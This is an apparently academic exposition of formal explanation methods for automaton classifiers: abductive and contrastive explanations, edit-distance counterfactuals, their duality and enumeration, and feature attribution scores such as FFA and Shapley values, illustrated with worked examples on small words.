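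Regular expressions are harder still. Cuartas Granada and colleagues show that finding a single AXp from a regular expression is PSPACE-hard under the any-string rule, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Their proof uses the empty set of positions. If no positions are kept, every word fits the pattern, so the empty set is an AXp exactly when the expression matches all words. It is then the only AXp, because any other set would contain unnecessary positions. An algorithm that finds an AXp would therefore also decide whether a regular expression matches every word, which is known to be PSPACE-complete.

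For a program that explains single decisions, a DFA with 1,024 states is a better starting point than a one-line regular expression, provided that the DFA fits in memory, although the regular expression is better for a human reader.

### Minimal and smallest explanations

An AXp is minimal in that no position in it is superfluous, but it need not be the smallest AXp. For example, the automaton for "contains bb" rejects aaa, and {2} is an AXp because ?a? never contains bb. {1, 3} is also an AXp, because a?a never contains bb and neither of the two a's is enough alone.

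The order in which the algorithm tries the positions determines which explanation it finds. Going from left to right, it frees the first letter, keeps the second, frees the third and returns {2}. If it starts with the second letter, it returns {1, 3}. On bbb, going from left to right gives the last two b's, since the algorithm frees early letters while later ones can still guarantee the label. Traces have the opposite bias, towards early symbols.

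Ignatiev and colleagues encountered this with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a network to distinguish two digits, for example 1 and 3, and freed the pixels one at a time from the top left corner to the bottom right. The explanation consisted mostly of pixels at the bottom of the picture. They concede that this explanation, though perfectly correct logically, may give users no reasonable hint of why the network chose the label. When they freed the pixels far from the centre first, they got explanations they thought more natural. An analyst can likewise free the least interesting symbols of a word first, but then the explanation depends partly on the analyst's judgment.

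Asking for the smallest explanation removes some of this arbitrariness but makes the search harder. For models in general, the problem is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class thought to be harder than NP. Ignatiev and colleagues tried both versions on small networks trained on twelve tabular datasets. On three of them, the search for smallest explanations did not finish within half an hour. On the other nine, the smallest explanations were on average about two features shorter at most. The largest gap was on a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, where the smallest explanations averaged 9.4 features instead of 11.4 but took an average of 2.89 seconds to find instead of 0.06. They concluded that the advantage of smallest explanations seems questionable.

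With a DFA, each check is fast, so the only difficulty is the number of sets to consider. There may be more than one smallest set, as with {1, 2} and {2, 3} for bbb. The alternative is to compute all AXps, which takes more work.

A minimal explanation can also be too long to read. For the digits, the explanations contained on average about 64% of the 784 pixels, or roughly 500. Explanations of sequences can be shorter. Fionda and colleagues explained why traces in six real event logs violated or satisfied temporal rules. Among the traces for which their program could list every explanation in time, the median AXp had four to six events or non-events, depending on the log.

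### Sufficient reasons and causes

A sufficient reason need not be a cause in the everyday sense. In aaa, the middle a guarantees rejection, so it is a sufficient reason, but the rejection doesn't depend on it because the automaton also rejects aba. In abab, each a is a cause, since changing either one leads to acceptance, but only the two together are a sufficient reason.

Fionda and colleagues make this difference precise for temporal logic. They use Meng and Alrajeh's definition, a special case of Halpern's theory of causality, in which a minimal cause of a violation is a minimal set of changes that would undo it. They prove that these causes are exactly the contrastive explanations, which answer the question "what change would alter the label?" AXps instead identify symbols that guarantee the label, so someone who reads {1, 3} as advice on what to change in abab would change more than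 necessary.

An AXp depends only on which words the automaton accepts, not on how it processes them, so it isn't a cause in a mechanical sense either. Erickson's fourteen-state automaton for "contains bb" and the three-state version give abab the same AXp, although they pass through different states while reading it. This is an advantage for explaining the decision, but an AXp can't explain how a particular machine works inside.

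### Guarantees over words that never occur

An AXp must guarantee the label whatever the other letters are, including for many strings that nobody will ever feed to the classifier. If the classifier reads English sentences, nearly all ways of filling the other positions produce gibberish. One may object that an explanation shouldn't have to account for gibberish, and that doing so makes AXps longer than necessary.

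Cooper and Amgoud set out a standard reply for fixed features, which is to state the constraints that real inputs satisfy and require the guarantee to hold only for inputs that meet them. Every ordinary AXp then contains an AXp of the restricted kind, so the shortest explanation never gets longer.

The idea carries over to words if a second DFA, C, accepts exactly the realistic ones. The condition X ⊆ L(A) becomes X ∩ L(C) ⊆ L(A). The deletion algorithm stays the same, but it uses an automaton that accepts a word if A accepts it or C rejects it, in place of A. If C has k states, this automaton has at most mk states, and the running time grows by at most a factor of k.

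In the running example, suppose that every real word begins with a. Then the AXp of abab shrinks from {1, 3} to {3}, because every real word that fits ??a? also fits a?a?, and the automaton rejects all words of that form. The first a drops out of the explanation because the assumption already guarantees it.

Restricting the inputs has a drawback, which Cooper and Amgoud also describe. It can produce explanations that are correct but irrelevant. Take an automaton that accepts every word beginning with a, and suppose that no real word begins with bb. The automaton accepts abab, and {1} is an AXp, as it should be. But under this restriction {2} is also an AXp, even though the second letter has no effect on whether the automaton accepts. If the second letter of a real word is b, the first can't be b, so it must be a, and the automaton accepts. With more complicated constraints, the number of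 such superfluous explanations can grow exponentially.

Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to discard an explanation if another one covers all the same realistic inputs and some more. This removes {2} here, because among four-letter words {2} covers only the four that begin with ab, while {1} covers all eight that begin with a. But the remedy fails if a and b strictly alternate in real words. Any single letter of abab then determines the other three, so each of the four positions is an AXp that covers only abab. Coverage therefore gives no reason to prefer the first letter, though it is the only one the automaton uses.

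This approach also requires a way to obtain the automaton C. For a file format or a network protocol, the specification may supply it. For natural language, nobody has a finite automaton that accepts exactly the sentences people write, and one learned from samples would contain errors. If C wrongly excludes words that do occur, the guarantee doesn't cover them.

It is sometimes better to keep the unrealistic strings. A filter for malicious traffic has to deal with people who choose their input precisely because no ordinary user would send it, so the original guarantee over all strings is more useful there.

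## Counterfactual and contrastive explanations: what change would alter the label

The automaton for "contains bb" rejects abab. A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a set of positions where changing the letters can get the word accepted. Here the first position alone is enough, and so is the third. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby word that the automaton accepts, together with the edits that produce it. One example is abb, produced by deleting the second a.

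### Which positions have to change

For a classifier κ with a fixed number of features and an input v with label c, a set Y of features is a weak CXp if

there is an x in F such that x_i = v_i for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A CXp is a weak CXp that stops being one if any feature is removed. An abductive explanation must hold for every input that fits it, whereas a CXp needs only one input with a different label. Fionda and colleagues say a CXp answers the question of why the input did not get some other label.

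Cuartas Granada and colleagues extend the definition to words as they did for AXps. Let A accept w. A candidate language Y is a weak CXp if it contains w and at least one word that A rejects, and it is a CXp if no smaller weak CXp lies inside it. The candidates are again patterns made from w. If every regular language were a candidate, the two-word language {w, w'} would be a CXp for any w' with a different label, however little it resembled w. They dismiss such pairs as not meaningful. But a counterfactual explanation is such a pair, so it needs a distance measure to exclude words that are far from w.

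If each freed position must hold exactly one symbol, abab has two CXps, {1} and {3}. Freeing positions 2 and 4, even together, cannot change the label, because the a's in positions 1 and 3 guarantee rejection.

A CXp identifies which positions to change but not which letters to put there, an omission that hardly matters with a two-letter alphabet but does with all twenty-six letters. Cuartas Granada and colleagues return to the automaton from the ceccd example and ask why it rejects accc. {1} is a CXp, and b is the only letter in that position that makes the automaton accept the word, giving bccc. {2, 4} is also a CXp, but of the 676 ways to fill those two positions, the automaton accepts only abcd and abce. A program that finds a CXp can also report one of these accepted words, because a failed inclusion check always yields a counterexample.

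The same example shows that a CXp need not have the smallest possible size. {2, 4} requires two replacements and {1} requires only one, but {2, 4} is still minimal because changing either of its positions alone does not alter the label. A search for the nearest accepted word would return bccc but not abcd.

The two notions also treat changes in length differently. Deleting the second a from abab gives abb, but no set of positions can express this edit if each freed position must hold exactly one symbol. Under that rule, the word b, which the automaton also rejects, has no CXp because no one-letter word contains bb. It does have a counterfactual, since inserting one b gives bb.

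More permissive rules for freed positions allow the length to change, but they make CXps less specific. If a freed position can hold any non-empty string, each of the four positions of abab is a CXp by itself, because any of them can hold bb. Cuartas Granada and colleagues found a similar effect with paths through a maze, written as sequences of steps. For one rejected path, the smallest CXp is {8, 11, 13} under the one-symbol rule but {13} under the non-empty-string rule, because a single replacement can then add as many steps as needed.

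To compute a CXp, their algorithm starts with every position free and goes through the positions one at a time, fixing each one if the pattern would still cover a word with a different label. Going from left to right on abab, it fixes the first a and the first b, because ab?? still covers abba. It can't fix the second a, since no word of the form aba? contains bb. It then fixes the last b, because ab?b covers abbb, and returns {3}. Going from right to left, it returns {1}. The running time is O(|Σ| m n²), the same as for an AXp.

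### The nearest word as a shortest path

Shvo and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation for a rejected word as the edits that turn it into an accepted word at the smallest possible edit distance. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one symbol and adds 1 to the distance. To find the nearest accepted word, they use the algorithm from Wagner's *Order-n correction for regular languages* (1974). Wagner designed it to repair strings that might contain errors and suggested using it for spelling correction.

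Allauzen and Mohri (2009), in *Linear-Space Computation of the Edit-Distance between a String and a Finite Automaton*, describe the search as a shortest-path problem. Each point in the graph is a pair (i, q), where i is the number of letters of the original word processed so far and q is the state that the automaton has reached on the edited word. There are four moves from (i, q):

- Keep the next letter x. This leads to (i + 1, δ(q, x)) and costs 0.
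- Replace the next letter with a different letter y. This leads to (i + 1, δ(q, y)) and costs 1.
- Delete the next letter. This leads to (i + 1, q) and costs 1.
- Insert a letter y. This leads to (i, δ(q, y)) and costs 1.

A path from (0, q0) to a pair (n, q) with q accepting turns the whole word into an accepted one, and its cost is the number of edits. The cheapest path therefore gives both the nearest word and the edits. For abab and the three-state automaton, the table shows the lowest cost of reaching each pair:

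| State | Nothing processed | a | ab | aba | abab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| q1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q2 (accepting) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The zeros mark the path of the unedited word, which ends in q1. The entry for q2 in the last column is 1, so one edit is enough. One of the single-edit paths to q2 keeps a and b to reach (2, q1), deletes the second a to reach (3, q1), and keeps the final b to reach (4, q2). The edited word is abb.

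Five accepted words are one edit away from abab: abb, bbab, abbb, abbab and ababb. All five are tied under the definition, so the explanation a user sees depends on how the program breaks ties.

The method is fast. Wagner's algorithm takes time proportional to the length of the word and, according to Allauzen and Mohri, to the square of the number of states. Their version takes O(n |A| log m) steps for a word of length n and an automaton with m states, where |A| is the total number of states and transitions. With 30 states, four symbols and a word of 100 letters, the graph has 3,030 points and at most nine moves from each. For an accepted word, the program can use the same method to find the nearest word that the automaton's complement accepts.

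If the search can only keep or replace symbols, it finds the nearest accepted word of the same length. The positions where this word differs from the original form a CXp of the smallest possible size, because a smaller one would give a nearer word. For a DFA, a single shortest-path search is therefore enough to find a smallest CXp.

Edits can also have different weights. Allauzen and Mohri allow any non-negative weight for each edit, which suits their applications in speech recognition and protein analysis. An analyst could give unlikely edits higher weights so that they count as larger changes.

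### A classifier that is already an automaton

Because Shvo and colleagues use DFAs as the classifiers themselves, a counterfactual for the DFA doesn't depend on how well it imitates a network.

The DISC system learns one DFA per label, which should accept the sequences with that label and reject all others. It first arranges the training sequences in a prefix tree, which has a node for each distinct beginning of a sequence. It then uses a solver for mixed integer linear programming, a general method for minimising a function when some of its variables must be whole numbers. Most of the variables here are yes-or-no, such as whether node n is assigned to state q. The constraints ensure that a single transition table can produce the assignment. For example, if two nodes share a state, the same next symbol must lead from both to the same next state.

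The solver minimises a sum of three terms:

- The first counts wrong decisions at all nodes of the tree, not only at the ends of sequences, which rewards a DFA for recognising a label early.
- The second counts transitions between different states.
- The third counts nodes that are not in one of two absorbing states, one accepting and one rejecting, which the automaton can never leave.

The last two terms and a cap on the number of states, such as 5 or 10, keep the DFA simple. Finding a smallest DFA that fits the sample perfectly, the usual goal of passive learning, works poorly on noisy data.

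In the coffee-machine example, set in an office building, the task is to infer a person's destination from a sequence of locations. The DFA for "coffee" rejects a sequence that starts in office A, passes through two hallways and ends at a restroom. The nearest accepted sequence ends at the coffee machine instead. DISC uses a template to state that the classifier would have accepted the trace if it had observed coffee instead of the restroom. The templates for the other two edits are similar. For a sequence of Android system calls rejected by the DFA for one malware family, DISC reports that the classifier would have accepted the trace without the call "read".

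These sentences are easy to read but can be wrong, because the template names a symbol without its position and the edit operations apply to the first occurrence. Suppose the input is abab and the nearest word is abb. The explanation would be that the automaton would have accepted the word if a had been removed, but removing the first a gives bab, which the automaton rejects. Shvo and colleagues say that they don't consider repeated symbols and that the fix is easy, which is true, since the template only has to include the position.

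A more serious limitation is that the counterfactual explains the decision of one DFA and not the final label. Several DFAs may accept the same sequence, or none may, so DISC uses Bayes' rule to combine their decisions and chooses the label with the highest score. A label's score is its prior probability times a ratio, which is how often its DFA makes this decision on sequences with the label divided by how often it does so on other sequences. Suppose an edit makes the coffee DFA accept, but the DFA for office B accepts too. If the coffee DFA accepts 80% of coffee sequences and 10% of others, its ratio is 8. If the office B DFA accepts 90% of office B sequences and 5% of others, its ratio is 18. With equal priors the final label is office B, so a user who followed the advice still doesn't get "coffee". A counterfactual about the final label would require searching over the states of all the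 DFAs at once, and each additional label multiplies the number of combinations.

Shvo and colleagues compared DISC with an LSTM on six datasets, each with at least seven labels. The table gives the percentage of complete test sequences that each method labelled correctly. The last column gives results for DFAs from a more traditional method, which fits the training data as closely as possible and minimises the number of states only as a secondary goal.

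| Dataset | Average length | DISC | LSTM | Closely fitted DFAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED (household tasks) | 7.5 | 99 | 99 | 94 |
| MIT-AR (sensors in a home) | 9.3 | 57 | 56 | 36 |
| StarCraft (game-playing programs) | 14.8 | 43 | 44 | 38 |
| Crystal Island (players' goals in a game) | 52.9 | 78 | 87 | 46 |
| BootCompleted (Android malware) | 206.0 | 59 | 65 | 69 |
| BatteryLow (Android malware) | 216.2 | 60 | 70 | 73 |

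DISC's accuracy is within a point of the LSTM's on the three datasets with short sequences and six to ten points lower on the others. These results are from 2020 and small datasets (283 to 3,872 sequences), so we can't infer from them how a DFA would compare with a current neural network. They show that, at the time, people could sometimes use an exactly analysable classifier with little or no loss of accuracy.

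Oddly, the closely fitted DFAs beat both DISC and the LSTM on the malware data. They were orders of magnitude larger than DISC's DFAs, which makes them impractical to read as diagrams. But a nearest-word search works well on large automata, so someone who only wants counterfactuals for individual decisions has less reason to insist on a small DFA.

Shvo and colleagues left the question of whether any of this helps users to a separate study.

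### Many edits for a simple reason

Cuartas Granada and colleagues argue that the distance to the nearest word with the other label can be a poor guide to why an automaton accepts or rejects an input. For example, the language b\* consists of the words without any a. The input aaaaa is five edits from the nearest accepted word, because every a must be deleted or replaced. There are six nearest words, from the empty word to bbbbb, depending on how many a's are deleted and how many are replaced. Yet each of the five positions is an AXp on its own, because a word with an a in that position is rejected whatever else it contains.

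The paper's proof uses the language of words with n consecutive a's and an input of 2n b's, which is rejected. Changing the label takes at least n edits. Fixing two b's, for instance those at positions 1 and n + 1, is enough to guarantee rejection at that length, since neither of the remaining stretches has room for n a's. (The paper gives positions 1 and n, which is a slip, because the last n letters are then free.) The edit distance therefore grows with n, while the AXps still have two positions.

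This is a good argument for having AXps, but it doesn't show that counterfactuals are wrong. Someone who wants aaaaa accepted has to make five edits, and telling them only that one a is the problem would be misleading. The argument applies to contrastive explanations as much as to edit distance, because the only CXp for aaaaa is the set of all five positions.

In other cases, the counterfactual is by far the better explanation. For the language of words with an even number of b's, for example, the AXp is the whole word, but a counterfactual needs only one edit. Which of the two is shorter depends on the language and the word, so a program that offers only one kind will sometimes give a long explanation when a short one exists.

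### Nearby words that could never occur

A word close to the input is useless as a counterfactual if it could not occur in practice. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino et al., 2025) studies this problem for business processes, where a sequence records the steps taken so far in a case and a classifier predicts how the case will end.

In an example from Buliga and colleagues, an estate agency receives a rental application. It runs an automatic check and then a manual one, phones the customer, approves the application, makes an offer, and phones again. The customer then books an appointment. The classifier predicts that the negotiation will fail. The paper lists five altered sequences that might reverse the prediction, but three of them break the agency's rules. One puts the manual check before the automatic one, which the agency never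 does. The other two mix phone calls with text messages or email, although the agency uses the same channel throughout a negotiation.

Such rules translate into temporal logic and then into a DFA that accepts exactly the sequences that obey them. Here the automaton describes the domain. The classifier is an XGBoost model, an ensemble of decision trees, and the method uses only its predictions.

Buliga and colleagues search for counterfactuals with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm scores each sequence in a population of candidates on whether it changes the prediction, how close it is to the original, how many steps it changes, how close it is to some sequence in the training data, and whether it obeys the rules. It keeps the better half, then makes new candidates by combining pairs of the remaining sequences (crossover) and by changing steps at random (mutation).

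They modify crossover and mutation so that neither can break a rule. Crossover copies every step that a rule mentions from the original sequence and takes only the remaining steps from the two parents. For mutation they offer two strategies:

- aPriori replaces steps that no rule mentions with other steps that no rule mentions.
- Online consults the DFA. A new step can replace an old one if both lead from the current state to the same next state. The rest of the run is then unchanged, so the DFA still accepts.

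Online allows more changes than aPriori, which keeps the two checks off limits everywhere. With Online, once the automatic check has taken place, the DFA for the rule about checks is in a state it never leaves, so this rule allows any later step to be replaced by any other.

Buliga and colleagues tested their two strategies on one synthetic log of insurance-style claims and two real logs of loan applications, with rules that mentioned 10%, 25% or 50% of the possible steps. They compared the strategies with an ordinary genetic algorithm, in which obeying the rules only contributes to the score, and with a "mutate and retry" version that repeats each mutation until the result obeys the rules. The table shows average results for the larger loan log (31,413 sequences) with rules that mention half of the steps. Diversity is the average share of positions in which two counterfactuals for the same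 input differ.

| Method | Steps changed | Diversity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 7.11 | 0.61 | 288 |
| Mutate and retry | 2.06 | 0.18 | 566 |
| aPriori | 1.06 | 0.11 | 261 |
| Online | 2.16 | 0.19 | 463 |

The ordinary algorithm's counterfactuals satisfied the rules 80% to 99% of the time on average, depending on how many steps the rules mentioned. The two new strategies raise this to 100% by construction. This is a real improvement, although for simple rules one could get most of the same benefit by discarding the counterfactuals that break them.

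The drop from seven changed steps to one or two is less impressive than it looks. When rules mention half of the possible steps, aPriori can't change any of those steps, so it has fewer changes available, which also explains the low diversity. On the claims log with rules that mention only 10% of the steps, all four methods change about 2.5 steps, and the differences are not statistically significant. Buliga and colleagues also describe their counterfactuals as more interpretable, but they measured distances and running times and didn't test the explanations on people.

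The guarantee excludes many good counterfactuals along with the bad ones. Every sequence that the modified crossover and mutation produce takes the same path through the rule automaton as the original. Replacing both phone calls with text messages would respect the agency's one-channel rule, but Online can't make that change because the first replacement leads to a different state. The method also only replaces steps, so it can't change a sequence's length. In the rental example, one of the two sequences that obey the rules has nine steps and the original has eight, so the algorithm could not have found it.

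These restrictions can be avoided if the classifier is itself a DFA. Let A be the classifier and C the automaton for the rules. The shortest-path search finds the nearest word that both accept if each point of the graph records a position, a state of A and a state of C. If C has k states, the graph grows by a factor of at most k. The search covers insertions and deletions, can take any path through C, and always finds a nearest permissible word if there is one. Suppose every real word begins with a. Of the five words nearest to abab, this excludes only bbab. If a and b strictly alternate in real words, the search correctly finds no word, because no such word contains bb and so no realistic change could alter the label.

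However, someone has to write the rules down. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024) also added temporal rules to a genetic search, but leaves rules about data other than the order of steps for later work. Without rules, plausibility has to come from statistics. Buliga and colleagues mention an earlier method, CREATED, that estimates how often each step follows another and multiplies these probabilities along the sequence. This needs no expert, but it can't distinguish rare sequences from forbidden ones, and it tends to favour short sequences because each extra step multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1.

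### Changes to a record and changes in the world

One of the acceptable counterfactuals in the rental example replaces the last step, booking an appointment, with sending the required documents, and the classifier then predicts success. This shows only that the classifier would label a different record differently. It doesn't show that the agency should ask the customer for the documents, though Buliga and colleagues encourage that reading a little when they write of alternative executions that reach a more favourable outcome. Perhaps customers send their documents when they have already decided to take the flat. The classifier would then correctly associate the documents with success, but asking a hesitant customer for them would not change the outcome.

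A causal counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, and it requires knowledge of how events cause other events. An edit to a sequence holds all the other steps fixed, but in reality they often depend on the one that changed. In the rental example, the agency did the manual check because the automatic one had failed. If the automatic check had succeeded, the later steps might have been different, and a search for the smallest number of edits ignores this. Rules like the agency's don't solve the problem, because they specify which sequences are possible, and two possible sequences can differ in ways that no single action could bring about.

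In the office example, the DFA would have classified the person as going for coffee if the record had ended at the coffee machine. Editing the record this way would change the label, but not what the person wanted.

These explanations do still support a causal claim about the classifier. A DFA's label depends only on the input word, so replacing the first a of abab with b causes the DFA to accept. Fionda and colleagues' result that contrastive explanations coincide with minimal causes should be read in this way, because the effect is whether a trace violates a formula and the causes are entries in the trace. Such a claim is enough for debugging a classifier. It is also enough for someone who controls the input completely, such as a programmer whose file a format checker has rejected, because the input is the thing they need to change, not a record of it.

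## Finding all explanations and weighing each position

The automaton from the ceccd example rejects the word accc, which has two AXps. The algorithm that frees one letter at a time returns {1, 4} if it goes from left to right. This gives the pattern a??c, in which the second letter looks irrelevant. If it goes from right to left, it returns {1, 2}, which gives ac??, and the last letter looks irrelevant. Both are correct, but either can mislead a reader who doesn't know about the other. Someone who saw only {1, 4} might change the last letter to get the word accepted, but that can't work because starting with ac guarantees rejection.

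A complete list of explanations avoids this problem. A word of n letters has 2^n sets of positions, too many to test one by one, so Cuartas Granada and colleagues use a relation between AXps and CXps to find all the explanations.

### How AXps and CXps determine each other

The automaton accepts exactly the strings that match the regular expression (abcd+)|(ab[c-z]e+)|(bc+da)|(bc+), where + means one or more of the preceding letter and [c-z] means any letter from c to z. Besides its two AXps, accc has the CXps {1} and {2, 4} from the previous section. Each AXp shares a position with each CXp.

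A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with every set in the collection. It is minimal if no element can be removed without missing one of those sets. A set that hits both {1} and {2, 4} must contain 1 and at least one of 2 and 4, so the minimal hitting sets are {1, 2} and {1, 4}, which are the AXps. Conversely, a set that hits both {1, 2} and {1, 4} must contain either 1 or both 2 and 4, so the minimal hitting sets are {1} and {2, 4}, which are the CXps.

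This holds for every word and every automaton. Let X be a set of positions to keep fixed:

- If X misses some CXp, then all the positions in that CXp are free, and changing them can alter the label. So X does not guarantee the label.
- If X does not guarantee the label, the positions outside X form a weak CXp. This contains a CXp, and X misses it.

So X guarantees the label exactly when it shares a position with every CXp, and the AXps are the minimal sets with this property. Exchanging the roles of AXps and CXps in this argument shows that the CXps are the minimal hitting sets of the AXps. The argument requires only that freeing more positions never removes a counterexample, so it holds for all three rules for replacing a symbol, as long as one compares explanations as sets of positions, not as languages.

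*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proved this duality for classifiers. It follows from an older result in logic that relates the minimal sets of contradictory constraints to the minimal sets whose removal resolves the contradiction. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds the consequence that a feature belongs to some AXp exactly when it belongs to some CXp. The third letter of accc belongs to no AXp or CXp, so it is irrelevant for both kinds of explanation.

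### An algorithm that completes both lists

The enumeration algorithm of Cuartas Granada and colleagues can target either kind of explanation. When it targets CXps, it starts with two empty lists and repeats these steps:

1. Find a minimal hitting set of the AXps on the list that does not contain a CXp already on the list. If there is none, stop.
2. Check whether freeing the positions in this candidate allows a different label.
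3. If it does, add the candidate to the list of CXps.
4. If it doesn't, the other positions guarantee the label. Free these one at a time, as in the algorithm for a single AXp, and add the resulting AXp to the list.

For accc, this takes four rounds:

| AXps so far | Candidate | Pattern | Accepted word that fits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | { } | accc | none | new AXp {1, 4} |
| {1, 4} | {1} | ?ccc | bccc | new CXp {1} |
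| {1, 4} | {4} | acc? | none | new AXp {1, 2} |
| {1, 4}, {1, 2} | {2, 4} | a?c? | abcd | new CXp {2, 4} |

The only minimal hitting sets of the two AXps are now {1} and {2, 4}. Both are already on the list, so the algorithm stops.

A candidate that passes the check in step 2 is always minimal. Removing any one of its positions would make it miss an AXp on the list, and that AXp would guarantee the label. A candidate that fails can't come up again, because the new AXp shares no position with it. So every round adds exactly one explanation, and the number of rounds equals the total number of AXps and CXps.

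A SAT solver finds the candidates. It has one variable per position, which is true if the position is in the candidate. Each AXp on the list adds the constraint that at least one of its positions is in the candidate, and each CXp adds the constraint that at least one of its positions is left out. After three rounds on accc, the constraints are "1 or 4", "not 1" and "1 or 2", which together force 2 and 4 into the candidate. The fourth round adds "not both 2 and 4", which leaves no solution. The solver uses only these constraints, and the automaton is used in the inclusion checks.

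When the algorithm targets AXps, a candidate is instead a set of positions to keep fixed, and each failed candidate yields a CXp. A warm start can first test each position by itself to find all one-position CXps. Every AXp must contain all of these positions, so the first candidate can include them. For accc, the warm start finds {1}. The candidate {1} fails because abcd also begins with a, which yields the CXp {2, 4}. The next two candidates, {1, 2} and {1, 4}, are the AXps.

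The duality also gives a way to find a smallest AXp without listing them all. Cuartas Granada and colleagues suggest choosing a hitting set with the fewest positions in each round. The first candidate to pass is a smallest AXp, because every AXp must hit the CXps found so far and no smaller set does. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern optimisation software can do it in practice, often faster than searching for a smallest explanation directly.

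### Too many explanations to list

A complete list of explanations can be enormous even for a tiny automaton. For example, a four-state automaton over {a, b} can divide a word into pairs of letters, positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, and accept if at least one pair is bb. It rejects a word of twenty a's, and the only way to change this is to turn both letters of some pair into b's. The CXps are therefore the ten disjoint pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, and so on up to {19, 20}. Each AXp contains exactly one position from each pair, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 AXps. A word of a hundred a's has more than a quadrillion AXps.

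Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove the general point with a similar language, in which a word of 26 capital letters has 13 CXps and 8,192 AXps. CXps can also outnumber AXps. For a word of twenty b's, which the four-state automaton accepts, the ten pairs are the AXps and there are 1,024 CXps.

In cases like these, a reader needs only the short list of CXps, since it determines the long list of AXps. However, the algorithm can't produce the short list without the long one. It might find all ten CXps early, but it has to work through all 1,024 AXps to confirm that there is no eleventh CXp.

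### Formal feature attribution

With dozens of explanations, a reader needs a summary. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, proposed formal feature attribution (FFA), which scores a feature by the share of AXps that contain it:

FFA(i) = (number of AXps that contain i) / (number of AXps)

Position 1 of accc is in both AXps, so its score is 1. Positions 2 and 4 are each in one AXp and score 0.5, and position 3 is in neither and scores 0.

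Scores of 0 and 1 have a clear meaning, while scores in between are harder to interpret. A score of 0 means that the position is in no AXp, and hence in no CXp. A score of 1 means that it is in every AXp, so it hits them all and is a CXp by itself. For example, the first letter of accc has a score of 1, and replacing it with b is enough to get the word accepted.

Cuartas Granada and colleagues describe FFA as an unbiased measure of each symbol's influence. It is unbiased in that it does not depend on the order in which an algorithm tries the positions. But it still reflects a choice to count every AXp equally, whether it has one position or fifty.

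In one of their mazes, the automaton accepts paths that reach the exit without hitting a wall. It rejects one path of 13 steps, for which they list eight AXps: {13}, {8, 9}, {8, 10}, {8, 11}, {7, 11}, {9, 11}, {10, 11} and {11, 12}. Position 11 is in five of these and gets the highest score. They conclude that it is the most important step, because moving up there with only two steps left is a bad decision.

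Position 13 gets one of the lowest scores, although it is the only position that guarantees rejection by itself. No 13-step path that ends with a move to the right can succeed. By duality, position 13 must also belong to every CXp. The CXps derived from the eight AXps are {8, 11, 13}, {9, 10, 11, 13} and {7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13}. Repairing this path at its present length therefore requires changing the last step.

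The table compares FFA with two other ways of counting. Yu and colleagues also define a weighted version, in which each AXp has one vote and divides it equally among its positions. The last column gives the share of CXps that contain the position. (Only the FFA scores come from Cuartas Granada and colleagues.)

| Position | FFA | Weighted FFA | Share of CXps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.625 | 0.313 | 0.67 |
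| 8 | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.67 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.67 |
| 13 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| 7 and 12 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.33 |

Counting CXps moves position 13 from the bottom to the top of the ranking. For this path, showing the user the three CXps would be simpler.

The distortion can be much worse. Suppose an automaton accepts a word only if it begins with b and at least one of the ten pairs of letters after the first letter is bb. It rejects a word of 21 a's. One AXp is {1}, since starting with a guarantees rejection, and the other 1,024 take one position from each pair. Every change that gets the word accepted must include the first letter, but its FFA is 1/1,025, or about 0.001, while every other position scores about 0.5. The weighted version still gives each of the others about fifty times the score of the first letter.

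The redundant AXps that Cooper and Amgoud warn about can have a similar effect, because FFA weights all AXps equally.

Both ways of counting AXps already existed in voting theory. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) points out that FFA and its weighted version correspond to the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices, which measure a voter's power in a committee. Voting researchers have proposed several such indices because no single one suits every purpose, and the same seems true of explanations.

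### Shapley values on automata

The best-known score of this kind is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. In machine learning it is usually called SHAP, and the players are the features of the input. For a word w of length n, let v(S) be the probability that a random word of length n gets the same label as w, given that it has the same letters as w at the positions in S. The Shapley value of position i is

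φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. This is the average amount by which v changes when i joins, if the positions join one at a time in random order.

For abab and the language "contains bb", with a and b equally likely at each position, the scores are:

| | 1 (a) | 2 (b) | 3 (a) | 4 (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFA | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
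| Shapley value | 0.292 | −0.125 | 0.375 | −0.042 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.5 because the probability of rejection is 1 for abab and 0.5 for a random four-letter word. The b's have negative values because a b makes bb more likely. The second a has a higher value than the first because it rules out bb in positions 2–3 and 3–4, while the first rules it out only in positions 1–2.

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* mentions the criticism that SHAP can give a positive score to a feature that is in no AXp. Similarly, the b's of abab are in no AXp but get negative scores. Whether this is a defect depends on the question being asked. The b's play no part in guaranteeing the rejection, but they affect how likely a word is to be rejected when only some of its letters are known. Yu and colleagues report that SHAP and LIME often fail to capture the real attribution, which is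 a fair criticism only if FFA is the right standard.

The word of 21 a's suggests that it isn't always. When both letters are equally likely, the first letter's Shapley value is about 0.23 and each other letter's is about 0.012, which describes the automaton's behavior much better.

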